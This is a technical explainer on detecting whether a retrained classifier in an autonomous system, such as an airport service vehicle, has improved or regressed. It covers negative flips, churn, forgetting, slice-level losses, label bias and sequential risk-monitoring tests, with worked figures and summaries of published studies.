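# Monitoring whether a retrained classifier in an autonomous system has become better or worse

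## A classifier that is retrained while the system is in service

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of categories. In an autonomous system such as a self-driving car, the input is usually a camera image or another sensor reading, and the category describes what is in it, such as a pedestrian, a truck or empty road. Engineers train the classifier rather than writing its sorting rules by hand. They give it a large collection of examples whose correct categories they already have, and adjust its internal numbers until its answers fit. Other software then uses the category to decide whether to brake, steer or carry on, often with no independent way of checking whether the category is right.

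Simpler equipment can't always replace a classifier. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of emergency braking. A laser can detect that something is ahead of the car, but not whether it is a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, or a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow slightly. A car that stopped for every object wouldn't need to distinguish between them, but it would be nearly useless.

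The classifier is trained on past examples, and conditions in service can differ from them. Ferreira and colleagues list ways this happens: snow, fog and darkness, defective camera pixels, an overturned truck, or people in winter coats in front of a pedestrian detector trained in summer. Sometimes the classifier also lacks a category it needs. If a dog crosses the road and "dog" isn't one of the categories, every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Engineers therefore gather newer examples, perhaps from a new city or a new camera, and retrain the classifier to produce a new version.

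Engineers also replace models for reasons unrelated to the outside world, such as making them smaller and faster. These replacements can do harm without anyone noticing. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), a study of how to check updates before release, replays pairs of old and new models on real data. In its experiments, storing a model's numbers at lower precision did almost no harm, but a related efficiency change that an engineer might well assume to be safe reduced accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points.

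The *incumbent* is the model currently in use, which an update would replace. The *candidate* is the retrained model that is meant to replace it or has just done so.

### How an update reaches the system

Conventionally, test vehicles collect data, engineers build a better model offline, and the car receives it at a service centre or over the air. This process is slow, but the model does not change between updates, so engineers have a fixed version to test.

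Fleets can shorten the retraining loop. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes vehicles that record selected events, such as emergency braking, close encounters and moments when perception diverges, and send them to a central training platform. New data automatically starts a training job, which adds a candidate model to a repository. Collection, training and deployment run in parallel.

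*AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version of such a loop. The vehicle carries a small model that finds and labels objects in about 5 milliseconds per image. A much larger model takes 130 milliseconds on the same hardware, which is too slow for driving, so it runs in the cloud on compressed video from the vehicle. The cloud system retrains the small model, using the larger model's outputs as the correct answers, and sends the new version back to the vehicle. In a trial on a public collection of driving images that neither model had previously been trained on, the small model's average precision for cars (a score from 0 to 100% that accounts for both missed objects and false detections) rose from 0.6% to nearly 60%.

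That is a large gain, but it applies to the new recordings, and the stand-in answers are far from perfect. The large model's average precision for people was only 45% on images of the kind it had trained on. The small model may learn to miss whatever the large model systematically misses.

Continuous on-board adaptation, in which the vehicle's own computer keeps adjusting the model during operation, is at the far end of the range. Zhu and colleagues train in the cloud instead, partly because a vehicle's computers have little capacity to spare from time-critical work. On-board adaptation also makes it harder to separate the incumbent from the candidate. Engineers may have no chance to test a new version before it takes over, unless the system saves copies at intervals. Yesterday's copy can then serve as the incumbent and today's as the candidate.

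### Risk depends on the model and on the conditions

Saying that one model is better than another requires a quantity to compare. Let $x$ be an input, $f(x)$ the model's answer and $y$ the true label, which is the correct answer as given by a person, a later observation or a more reliable sensor. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ assigns a penalty to the answer $f(x)$ when $y$ is correct. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Engineers can also give some errors a larger loss than others, for example by penalizing a missed person more than a needless stop.

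The operating distribution, $P_t$, is the mix of inputs and true answers that the system meets at the present time $t$. The risk of the model is its average loss on that mix:

$$R_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

If each error costs 1, the risk is just the error rate. A risk of 0.025 then means one wrong answer in forty.

The formula contains both a model and a distribution, and either can change. Much of the literature on monitoring holds the model fixed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), for example, treats an excessive rise in a deployed model's risk above its level under nominal conditions as the sign of a harmful shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a sensible alarm should ignore benign shifts. The operator defines "excessive"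 by setting a tolerance in advance, which is the largest rise in risk it will accept. When a retrained model goes into service, however, $f$ changes too, quite possibly at the same time as conditions such as the weather. A rise or fall in the error rate could then come from the new model or from the changed conditions.

### Why a stored test set does not settle the matter

Before release, engineers score the candidate on a test set, which consists of stored inputs with true labels that they kept out of training. The score estimates the candidate's risk on the distribution those inputs came from, so it estimates $R_t$ only to the extent that current data resemble the test set.

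The resemblance failed badly in the same cloud-retraining trial. Before any retraining, the small model of Zhu and colleagues had an average precision of 49% for cars on held-out images from the collection that supplied its training data, but only 0.6% on the other collection. The drop seems too steep to be explained by scenery alone. The two collections also differ in image size, which may account for part of it. A vehicle with a replaced camera could face the same problem.

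Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of research on monitoring, separate several kinds of change that a stored test set can miss:

- Feature drift is a change in the inputs, $P(x)$: more images with snow in them, say.
- Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between an input and its correct answer. If an airport adopts a new rule under which a certain cone marks a closed area, an identical picture of the cone now needs a different label.
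- Prediction drift is a change in the mix of answers that the model gives. As long as the model stays the same, it can only come from a change in the inputs, which may be as harmless as heavier traffic.

Leest and colleagues write that concept drift usually reduces accuracy, while feature and prediction drift might be harmless. They add that failures often occur in a small part of the inputs, where an overall score won't reveal them. A part that is evaluated separately, such as pedestrians at night, is called a slice.

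Refreshing the test set with recent recordings helps, but recordings are fixed, whereas a vehicle's actions change what it meets next. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *ContinualDrive*, though for planners, the programs that choose a vehicle's path, rather than classifiers. They repeatedly updated two planners on logs of real driving and scored the results in two ways. One score measured how far the planned path lay from the path in the log. The other came from a simulator in which the vehicle followed the planner's choices, and those choices affected what happened next. For one of the planners, the final version scored better than the original against the logs in 6 of 12 runs, but worse in the simulator in all 12.

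Li and colleagues offer this as proof that such reversals exist, not as an estimate of their frequency. They had also trained the original version of that planner themselves, so it was not a product in service. Stored scores were still of some use, because both methods exposed the runs in which the other planner collapsed completely. It still seems unwise to assume that classifiers are exempt from such reversals, since a classifier's outputs also affect where the vehicle goes, and therefore its next inputs.

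Measuring the classifier's errors during operation requires true labels, which the vehicle does not have when it classifies an image. A person can label images afterwards, but this takes time and money. Sometimes the vehicle drives closer and a later image makes clear what the earlier one showed. Even then, the labeled inputs may be unrepresentative. If vehicles upload mainly emergency stops and close encounters, the error rate in the uploads can be far from the error rate in ordinary driving.

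### What a monitor can measure

A monitor is a program that collects data during operation and raises an alarm when something differs from what its designers expect. A performance monitor estimates the classifier's risk, which determines whether an update helped. It counts the classifier's errors when true labels are available and must otherwise rely on a substitute.

An input monitor compares sensor data with a reference, usually the training data or a written description of the intended conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions, using the example of software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, meaning the weather, lighting, position and other conditions engineers designed it for. The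 other rejects out-of-distribution inputs, which differ markedly from the training data. Neither needs true labels, which explains much of their appeal.

Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Guérin, call out-of-distribution detection a rough proxy for errors at best, because a model may classify an unfamiliar image correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly. They therefore have a separate category for monitors that use the model's internal states or outputs to identify inputs on which it is likely to fail. These monitors are meant to detect errors on individual inputs, whereas a performance monitor, in the sense used here, is meant to track average performance.

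An input monitor that works on the raw images also cannot show whether a candidate model is better than the incumbent. Its reading is the same whichever model is installed, because the snow is the same. It can still detect that conditions have moved away from the training data.

Engineers can also monitor the behaviour of the whole system, as safety engineers did long before learned classifiers arrived. Ferreira and colleagues describe a typical rule for a mobile robot, which compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that the laser detects and intervenes if the gap is too small. Such a rule needs no true labels and no access to the classifier, and it addresses what people care about most, whether the machine hits somebody. But it provides weak evidence about an update, because an intervention may stem from the brakes, the planner or a pedestrian who stepped out suddenly,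 and a classifier can get a good deal worse before interventions visibly increase.

### What people monitor in practice

Published work on monitoring tends to focus on what is easy to measure. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications, 100 from journals, conferences and workshops and 36 from the grey literature (preprints, theses, websites and tool manuals). Input data drift and model performance were among the aspects monitored most. Data drift alone accounted for 18% of the monitored aspects in the formal literature and 26% in the grey literature. People who monitored performance mainly compared predictions with true labels. Monitoring with few or no labels made up only 3.3% of the stated goals, although the review notes that true labels are often unavailable during operation and that drift then serves as a proxy.

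Engineers often set the thresholds informally. Leest and colleagues report rules based on one person's judgement, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, with the reasoning left in chat messages or private notes.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a newer review by largely the same team as the 2025 one, is stricter about evidence of real use. It accepted only sources on systems in live operation or on tools that practitioners had built or used. In the 94 sources that qualified, the things most often monitored were operational performance (response times, failures, cost), feature drift, safety and prediction drift. Concept drift, the kind most likely to do damage, was monitored in only two. Just one source dealt with models that run on the device itself, as a vehicle's classifier does.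 Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and nine reported an evaluation in live operation.

These are counts of publications, about half of which cover generative AI, so they are a poor guide to what vehicle makers do privately. Still, judging by these counts, an engineer who wants to monitor a retrained classifier on a vehicle will probably find few tested designs to copy.

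### An airport vehicle in winter

A simple example with invented figures will make the later arguments easier to check. A driverless service vehicle carries equipment between an airport terminal and parked aircraft. Its camera classifier labels what lies ahead as a person, another vehicle, an aircraft, a loose object or clear ground. Each wrong label has a loss of 1, so the risk equals the error rate.

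The incumbent errs on 2.5% of images in summer. In winter, with snow on the ground, low sun and ground staff in heavy coats, it errs on 4.0%. During the winter the operator installs a candidate, which errs on 3.4% of the images that the vehicle now meets. In symbols:

$$R_{\text{summer}}(\text{incumbent}) = 0.025, \quad R_{\text{winter}}(\text{incumbent}) = 0.040, \quad R_{\text{winter}}(\text{candidate}) = 0.034$$

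These are the actual risks, which the operator does not know. It has test scores from before the update, a stream of unlabelled images, and perhaps a few hundred labelled ones. Even if it knew all three risks, whether the update made things better or worse would depend on which of the incumbent's figures it compared with the 3.4%.

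## What counts as an improvement or a regression

The airport operator can set the candidate's winter error rate of 3.4% against three different figures:

- The incumbent's error rate on the same winter images is 4.0%, so the candidate is better by 0.6 percentage points. An operator choosing which of the two models should run today needs this comparison.
- The incumbent's error rate last summer was 2.5%, so the candidate looks worse by 0.9 points. Someone who wonders why the vehicle makes more mistakes than it did in July would start here.
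- A fixed requirement, say at most 3.0%, may apply to whichever model is in charge. The candidate fails it, and so does the incumbent. The operator may have to restrict the vehicle even though the update helped.

A *regression* is an update that makes the model worse on the operating distribution, so establishing one requires comparing the updated model with the incumbent on present inputs. A fixed performance requirement is still necessary because small regressions can add up. Suppose the operator accepts any candidate whose error rate is at most 0.2 percentage points above the incumbent's. Ten updates that each use the full tolerance would raise the error rate by 2 percentage points without breaking the rule.

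### Separating the update from the weather

Let $f$ be the incumbent, $g$ the candidate, $s$ the earlier time and $t$ the present. The vehicle's records contain errors of the incumbent in summer and of the candidate in winter, so they give only the total change, $R_t(g) - R_s(f)$. Adding and subtracting the incumbent's present risk splits this total into two parts:

$$R_t(g) - R_s(f) = \underbrace{R_t(g) - R_t(f)}_{\text{update effect}} + \underbrace{R_t(f) - R_s(f)}_{\text{environment effect}}$$

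In the example, the environment added 1.5 percentage points to the error rate and the update removed 0.6, for a net rise of 0.9. An operator who saw only the net rise might well restore the old model, which would raise the error rate to 4.0%.

The operator cannot observe $R_t(f)$ once the incumbent is out of service. To estimate it, the operator has to keep running the incumbent on the same images without letting it control the vehicle, or store the images and run it on them later. Either way, the operator also needs true labels for the images.

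The split also depends on the order of the two changes. If the candidate would have misclassified 2.8% of the summer images, adding and subtracting $R_s(g)$ instead gives an update effect of +0.3 points and an environment effect of +0.6, which again total 0.9. The update effect changes sign because the candidate is better than the incumbent in snow and worse in sunshine. A decision in January should use the winter figure, since the vehicle is driving in winter. By April, the same unchanged candidate may be the worse choice.

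### Gains and losses inside the average

Suppose someone labels 10,000 winter images and runs both models on them.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 9,490 | 110 |
| Incumbent wrong | 170 | 230 |

Of the 230 images that both models get wrong, they give the same wrong answer on 210 and different wrong answers on 20.

A *negative flip* is an input that the incumbent classified correctly and the candidate gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Images on which both models are right, or both wrong, contribute nothing to the difference between the error rates, so the update effect is the share of negative flips minus the share of positive flips:

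$$R_t(g) - R_t(f) = 1.1\% - 1.7\% = -0.6\%$$

The disagreement rate also includes the 20 images with two different wrong answers, so it is 3.0%.

The two error rates don't determine these figures. With rates of 4.0% and 3.4%, the models might disagree on as little as 0.6% of the images, if the candidate fixed 60 errors in 10,000 images and changed nothing else, or as much as 7.4%, if the two models never failed on the same image.

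An update can weaken a model's resistance to manipulated inputs as well as its accuracy, so the new model may be worse even on some of the 9,490 images that both models get right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) therefore counts robustness negative flips separately from ordinary ones.

### Churn and negative flips

*Launch and Iterate*, a 2016 conference paper by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, defines *churn* as the rate at which successive models disagree. In its example, accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. Churn can be as low as 1%, if every change corrects an error, or as high as 19%, if the new model corrects errors in 10% of cases and introduces new ones in 9%. Confirming the improvement takes ten labelled disagreements when churn is 1% and almost a thousand when it is 19%.

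They also showed that much churn is avoidable. Using three public datasets and three learning methods, they trained a second model on the true labels, mixed with the first model's answers wherever the first model had been correct. Churn fell by 14 to 46% across all nine combinations, and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues later proved in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) that distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one's outputs, is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn.

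Churn is easy to measure because it needs no true labels, but it counts repairs (positive flips) and new failures (negative flips) alike. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) separated the two and made reducing the negative flip rate a goal in its own right. They tested two copies of one network, trained from different random starting values, on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but their predictions differed on 10.4% of the test images. Equal accuracy means that positive and negative flips balance, so replacing one network with the other could introduce new errors on up to 5.2% of the images without improving accuracy.

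*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) relates predictive churn, the change in individual predictions after a model is updated, to the many models that perform almost equally well on average but give conflicting answers on individual inputs. Retraining may produce any of these models.

Larger gains in accuracy seem to reduce negative flips but don't eliminate them. When Yan and colleagues retrained a small network of the same design, the error rate stayed at about 30% and 6.4% of images were negative flips. Replacing it with a much better network lowered the error rate to 22.9%, but 4.0% of images were still negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that language model updates with smaller gains also tend to produce more negative flips. The ratio of new failures to net improvement is probably worst when a vehicle's classifier is routinely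 retrained, because nobody expects more than a modest gain.

The rate needs some care when people compare it across papers. Yan and colleagues divide the negative flips by all inputs, which gives 1.1% for the airport candidate. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the inputs that the old model got right. That hardly matters at the airport (1.15%), but the 6.4% of the retrained small network would become 9.2%. Yan and colleagues also define a relative rate, which divides by the number of negative flips one would expect if the two models' errors had nothing to do with each other:

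$$\text{NFR}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{NFR}}{(1 - R(f))\,R(g)}$$

For the airport candidate, this ratio is 0.011 / (0.96 × 0.034), or about 0.34. The candidate makes about a third as many new mistakes as an unrelated model with the same error rate would.

An update should reduce errors while causing few negative flips. A negative flip rate of zero isn't a sensible goal by itself, because an unchanged copy of the old classifier achieves it. The known methods for meeting both aims have drawbacks. Yan and colleagues trained the new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one had classified correctly. For the retrained small network, negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% at almost the same error rate. For an update to a larger network, they fell from 4.9% to 2.9%, but the error rate was 26.5% instead of 25.9%. When the old and new classifiers each averaged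 the outputs of 16 networks, negative flips fell to 1.7% without that increase in error, but few vehicles could spare the computing power. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), which gives a model the option of declining to answer, sets a limit on the negative flip rate and improves another measure within that limit. An operator could write an acceptance rule for updates in the same form.

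Much of the newer work concerns language models. Sheng and Lu tested whether measures such as the new model's confidence and the distance between the old and new models' outputs could predict which inputs will flip. Across six pairs of successive models, no measure was consistently best for all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. Of the three cases they discuss in detail, one showed a clear net gain of 1.8 points. Reverting to the old model fixes some failures but also loses some of the new model's correct answers.

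### Forgetting

A neural network that continues training on new data tends to lose what it had learned from the old. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. They usually measure it by training a network on a series of tasks and testing it on all the earlier tasks after each stage. If $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after stage $i$, the forgetting on task $j$ after stage $k$ is the drop from the best accuracy that any earlier version reached:

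$$F_{k,j} = \max_{i<k} a_{i,j} - a_{k,j}$$

With summer and winter as the tasks, the airport candidate shows 0.3 points of forgetting on summer, where its accuracy is 97.2% and the incumbent's was 97.5%. This is the update effect on the summer distribution, from the alternative split above. Forgetting is not a regression as long as it affects only conditions that the vehicle no longer meets, but this loss will become one when summer returns to the airport.

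Negative flips are different from forgetting, although the two often occur together. *FlipGuard* (2024) distinguishes them by task: forgetting concerns earlier knowledge that a model loses when it learns something new, while update regression concerns the same task before and after an update. The two ImageNet networks with equal accuracy were each trained from scratch, so neither had anything to forget, but they still disagreed on a tenth of the images. A forgetting score is also an average over a task, so it can be zero when hundreds of flips in opposite directions cancel out.

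Starting from the old model's weights doesn't prevent flips either. Yan and colleagues tested this too, and the new models still produced them.

Adding a category, such as the missing "dog" of the previous section, tends to cause both. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on some of the categories in an image collection, then trained a new one on all of them. On CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred categories, the error rate on the original categories rose from 33.3% to 40.4%, and 14.0% of the test images were negative flips. On ImageNet, 9.2% were negative flips. Part of this is unavoidable, since a model with more categories has more ways to be wrong. But Ricci and colleagues argue that new categories also crowd the old ones, so that the correct category outscores the others by a smaller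 margin.

The remedy adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories during training and removes it afterwards. Because the old categories get no bonus, the network has to learn a wider margin for them. To protect accuracy on the new categories, the network is also trained to imitate a second model that was trained normally on all the data. Negative flips fell to 9.3% and 6.1%, and the overall error rate was slightly lower than without the remedy. This trade-off is better than most, but the update is still far from free of regressions.

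### Slices and the weight of an error

Losses matter more when they are concentrated in one kind of input. Suppose crouching people appear in 1% of the winter images, and the incumbent misclassifies 5% of the images of crouching people while the candidate misclassifies 15%. In 10,000 winter images, errors on crouching people rise from 5 to 15, and errors on all other images fall from 395 to 325. The overall error rate improves from 4.0% to 3.4%, as before, but the vehicle becomes three times as likely to misclassify a crouching person, such as a mechanic kneeling by a wheel.

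The arithmetic is general. If slice $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the inputs and the slices don't overlap, then

$$R(f) = \sum_k w_k R_k(f)$$

and a slice that makes up 1% of the inputs can never move the total by more than one point, even if the model fails on all of it.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found reversals of this kind between language-model versions. Each model answered 2,000 exam questions ten times, so that lasting changes could be told apart from random variation. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average score rose by 2.8 points. The model got reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%, with a net gain in physics, economics and psychology and a net loss in law. In a second pair of models, the net loss was in physics. The 12.7% should be read with some caution, because shuffling the version labels at random gave a figure at least as high. The differences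 between subjects, however, were well beyond what chance would produce.

One response is to weight errors by their consequences. If an error on a crouching person has weight $c$ and any other error has weight 1, the incumbent's weighted error total over the 10,000 images is $5c + 395$ and the candidate's is $15c + 325$. The totals are equal at $c = 7$, so the update is an improvement if $c$ is below 7 and a regression if it is above 7.

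Few people would put the value below 7, so this case is easy. But the weights are hard to set in general, for several reasons:

- No measurement of the classifier supplies them. Somebody has to decide how many needless stops are worth one missed person, and needless stops can injure people too.
- The harm depends on circumstances that the label doesn't contain. If the classifier misses a person sixty metres away and gets the next image right, nothing happens. At six metres the same mistake may be fatal.
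- High weights make the result hang on very few images. In a labelled sample of 500, the operator would expect about five crouching people and, from either model, less than one error on them.

The operator could instead set a separate limit for each important slice. This avoids having to weigh errors on mechanics against errors on traffic cones. But with enough slices, almost any update will make at least one of them worse, and the operator will either block nearly every update or start granting exceptions. A short list of slices, written down before the candidate exists, seems the most workable compromise.

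Limits on individual changes may also fail to protect the balance between kinds of error. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that its developers let improve itself in rounds. In one round it adopted seven changes together, each safe on its own. Afterwards it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, whereas it had previously been better at recognising fakes. Ten further rounds did not restore the earlier balance.

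### People who are used to the old errors

An update can also cause harm when the people who work with the system rely on what they learned about the old version. A remote supervisor may have learned that the vehicle's classifier is unreliable near fuel trucks and dependable at the gates, and so watch the screens more closely when the vehicle is near fuel trucks. If the retrained classifier is much better near fuel trucks but slightly worse at the gates, a supervisor who keeps this habit will be paying too little attention at the gates.

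In 2019, Bansal and colleagues ran experiments in which people made repeated decisions with the help of an AI system. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that the joint performance of person and system fell when an update after 75 rounds contradicted what users had learned about the system's errors. The same article argues that developers can often train a more compatible update without losing much accuracy. When they can't, they should explain to users how the model has changed.

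A common measure of *backward compatibility* is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. For the airport candidate it is 9,490 out of 9,600, or 98.9%. It equals one minus the negative flip rate as Sheng and Lu define it, so it assumes that users relied on the old model wherever it was correct. Real users know only a few rough patterns in where the old model was right, so one flip at the gates may upset the supervisor's expectations more than twenty scattered ones.

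### A more accurate classifier in a less safe vehicle

Software can depend on a classifier's old errors, just as people can, and this is the hardest case for the definitions. Suppose the incumbent tends to label people who are partly hidden behind equipment as loose objects. The engineers noticed this and tuned the planner to stop for any loose object near a parked aircraft. The candidate labels most of these people correctly. But on 20 of 10,000 images the two models give different wrong answers, and there the candidate labels the hidden person as clear ground, so the planner no longer stops.

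The candidate's error rate is lower. None of the 20 images is a negative flip, because the incumbent was wrong about them too. If the operator treats hidden people as a slice, the error rate in that slice also goes down. Yet these changes from one wrong answer to another are the most dangerous in the update. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) calls such changes benign, which is reasonable when all wrong answers are equally useless. Only two of the quantities above reflect them. The disagreement rate includes them but doesn't distinguish them from repairs. A weighted loss accounts for them properly if it penalises "person labelled as clear ground" more than "person labelled as loose object".

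But how bad each mistake is depends on how the planner responds to it. With a planner that ignored loose objects, both mistakes would be equally bad. Whether this candidate is an improvement therefore depends on which planner uses it.

Engineers should often respond by retuning the planner, but the retuned planner then needs its own tests, and retuning doesn't always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) examined a system that estimates distances from a pair of cameras and passes them to programs that detect cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance model with one that scored better on its own test, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28, and retrained the detectors to suit it. One car detector's average precision still fell from 39.9% to 38.8%, and the matching pedestrian detector's fell from 34.4% to 27.6%. A second pedestrian detector's average precision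 barely changed.

The cause was that the new distance model was better within twenty metres but worse beyond that, where most of the cars were. The test counted pedestrians only within twenty metres, so the pedestrian detector should have improved, but Wu and colleagues think the noisier distant examples spoiled its training. When they trained the detector on nearby pedestrians alone, switching to the new distance model raised its score from 30.5% to 34.2%, about what the original pair of models had scored.

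## Raising an alarm from true labels that arrive during operation

After installing a retrained classifier, an operator can estimate its risk most directly by collecting true labels for some of the images it classifies. These labels can come from human review or from a closer view moments later. A second sensor can also sometimes check part of an answer. For example, if a laser detects something solid where the classifier reported clear ground, the classifier was wrong.

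The laser check is almost immediate, the closer view takes seconds, and a reviewer may need days. The wait for a label adds in full to the *detection delay*, the time or number of inputs between a harmful change and the alarm. Because of this wait, some labels arrive after an update for images classified before it, so the vehicle has to store, with each image, the version of the model that classified it.

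### Which images get a label

The classifier's own answers affect which true labels arrive. Suppose the airport candidate gets 340 of 10,000 winter images wrong, a true error rate of 3.4%. It reports clear ground on 9,000 images, and 180 of these answers are wrong. The vehicle drives on in these cases, so a closer view soon supplies all 9,000 true labels. On the other 1,000 images it reports some obstacle, and 160 of these answers are wrong. The vehicle then stops or turns away, and it gets a closer view in only 100 cases, which include 16 of the errors. The operator therefore sees 196 errors in 9,100 labelled images, or 2.2%, and might conclude that the candidate does better in snow than the incumbent did in summer.

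Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. The result of a diagnostic test affects which patients get the biopsy that would confirm it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case, in which the prediction can also change the outcome. In its example, a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will need an unplanned readmission within 30 days, and clinicians tend to book follow-up appointments for those at high risk. An appointment may prevent the readmission, and the warning then looks mistaken. Even among patients who received the same treatment, the share of warnings that come true looks too low and the share of correct all-clears looks too high. This second problem mostly doesn't affect a classifier of objects, because braking doesn't change what an object is. It can affect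 a classifier that predicts whether a pedestrian is about to cross, because the pedestrian may react to the braking.

One correction is to weight each labelled image by the inverse of its chance of getting a label. Counting each of the 100 images ten times gives 180 + 160 = 340 errors, the right total. But the operator has to know those chances. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) use a hospital's sepsis warning system as their example in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. They doubt that anyone could estimate the chances accurately, because clinicians' trust in the system changes over time. They propose monitoring performance separately for each kind of prediction.

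At the airport, that means one error rate for "clear ground" (2%) and another for all other answers (16%). Both rates are correct if, among images with the same answer, the wrong ones are as likely to get a label as the right ones. Feng and colleagues show that even when this condition fails, changes remain detectable if the bias stays constant over time. A retrained classifier may change the bias, because it may change where the vehicle stops and therefore which labels arrive.

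The simplest protection is to choose some images for human review at random, regardless of the classifier's answer. The tests below work best with labels collected this way.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose reviewers label 200 random images a week, and every week the operator runs an ordinary significance test on all labels so far, with a false-alarm probability of 10%. That probability holds for one test on a sample whose size the operator chose in advance. If ten tests used separate data, the probability of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The weekly tests share most of their data, so the probability rises more slowly, but it keeps rising towards 100%. This happens because the running average fluctuates around the true value, and its largest deviations shrink slightly more slowly than an ordinary confidence bound does, so one eventually crosses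 the bound.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* demonstrates this with simulated yes-or-no data whose true mean is 0.6. The ordinary lower bound on the mean after $t$ observations is

$$\bar Z_t - z_\delta\,\frac{\hat\sigma_t}{\sqrt t}$$

where $\bar Z_t$ is the average so far, $\hat\sigma_t$ its estimated standard deviation per observation, and $z_\delta$ a constant that depends on the permitted false-alarm probability $\delta$, here 10%. With a single check, the bound exceeded the true mean about as often as permitted. With continuous checks over 1,000 observations, the false-alarm rate quickly rose past 10%.

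The operator could divide the 10% among the checks, giving the first check half of it, the second a quarter, and so on. This is valid, but the constant $z$ then grows roughly with the square root of the number of checks, which cancels the narrowing from the additional data, so the bound never converges to the true value. If the shares shrink more slowly, the bound does narrow, but in the same simulations it remained looser than one designed for continuous checking.

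Such a bound comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals constructed so that the probability that every interval contains the true value is at a stated level. A 95% confidence sequence has a 5% chance of missing the true value even once over an unlimited number of looks, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing it at each look.

### A test that permits continuous checking

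The test in *Tracking the risk*, which later work calls supervised risk monitoring, compares a model's risk in service with its risk under reference conditions. Let $R_0$ be the reference risk, $R_i$ the risk when the $i$-th labelled input arrives, and $\bar R_t$ the average of $R_1$ to $R_t$, called the running risk. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: \bar R_t \le R_0 + \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } t, \qquad H_1: \bar R_t > R_0 + \varepsilon \ \text{ for some } t$$

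The procedure has four steps:

1. Before deployment, run the model on labelled reference data and compute an upper bound $U_0$ that lies below $R_0$ with probability at most $\delta_S$.
2. As labels arrive, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk from a confidence sequence, so that the probability of $L_t$ ever exceeding $\bar R_t$ is at most $\delta_T$.
3. Raise the alarm as soon as $L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$.
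4. Otherwise continue, for as long as the model is in service.

If $H_0$ is true, an alarm can occur only if $L_t$ has at some time exceeded the running risk or $U_0$ lies below the reference risk. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. The distribution may drift in any way during operation, but the losses must have a known maximum. An operator can still use the test after giving errors on crouching people a weight of 7, though a wider range of possible losses generally widens the bounds and delays alarms.

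The choice of bound matters a lot when errors are rare. If the reference data contain 25 errors in 1,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that ignores how little the losses vary, gives an upper bound of 6.4% at $\delta_S = 0.05$. An exact calculation for yes-or-no losses gives about 3.5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm threshold is 7.4% using Hoeffding's inequality and 4.5% using the exact calculation.

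The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm may mean that few labels have arrived. The alarm compares the model's current risk with its own reference risk, so at the airport it could go off for the candidate in winter even though the incumbent would be doing worse. If the requirement is absolute, the operator can replace $U_0 + \varepsilon$ with a fixed limit, such as an accuracy of 80%.

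### Corruptions that did harm and corruptions that did not

*Tracking the risk* tests the procedure on two collections of altered images, one of which is MNIST-C, a set of artificially damaged handwritten digits. A small network trained on clean digits received batches of 50 images that were either clean or altered by motion blur, a zigzag line or a shift of the digit within the frame. The tolerance was a 10-point rise in the error rate. Over 50 runs, only the shifted digits consistently set off the alarm, although they arguably look the least damaged to a person. Five separately trained networks showed the same weakness on shifted digits.

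The experiment on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, used a classifier that gives a list of possible categories. The loss was 1 if the list omitted the correct category, and the tolerance was 5 points. Only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused an alarm.

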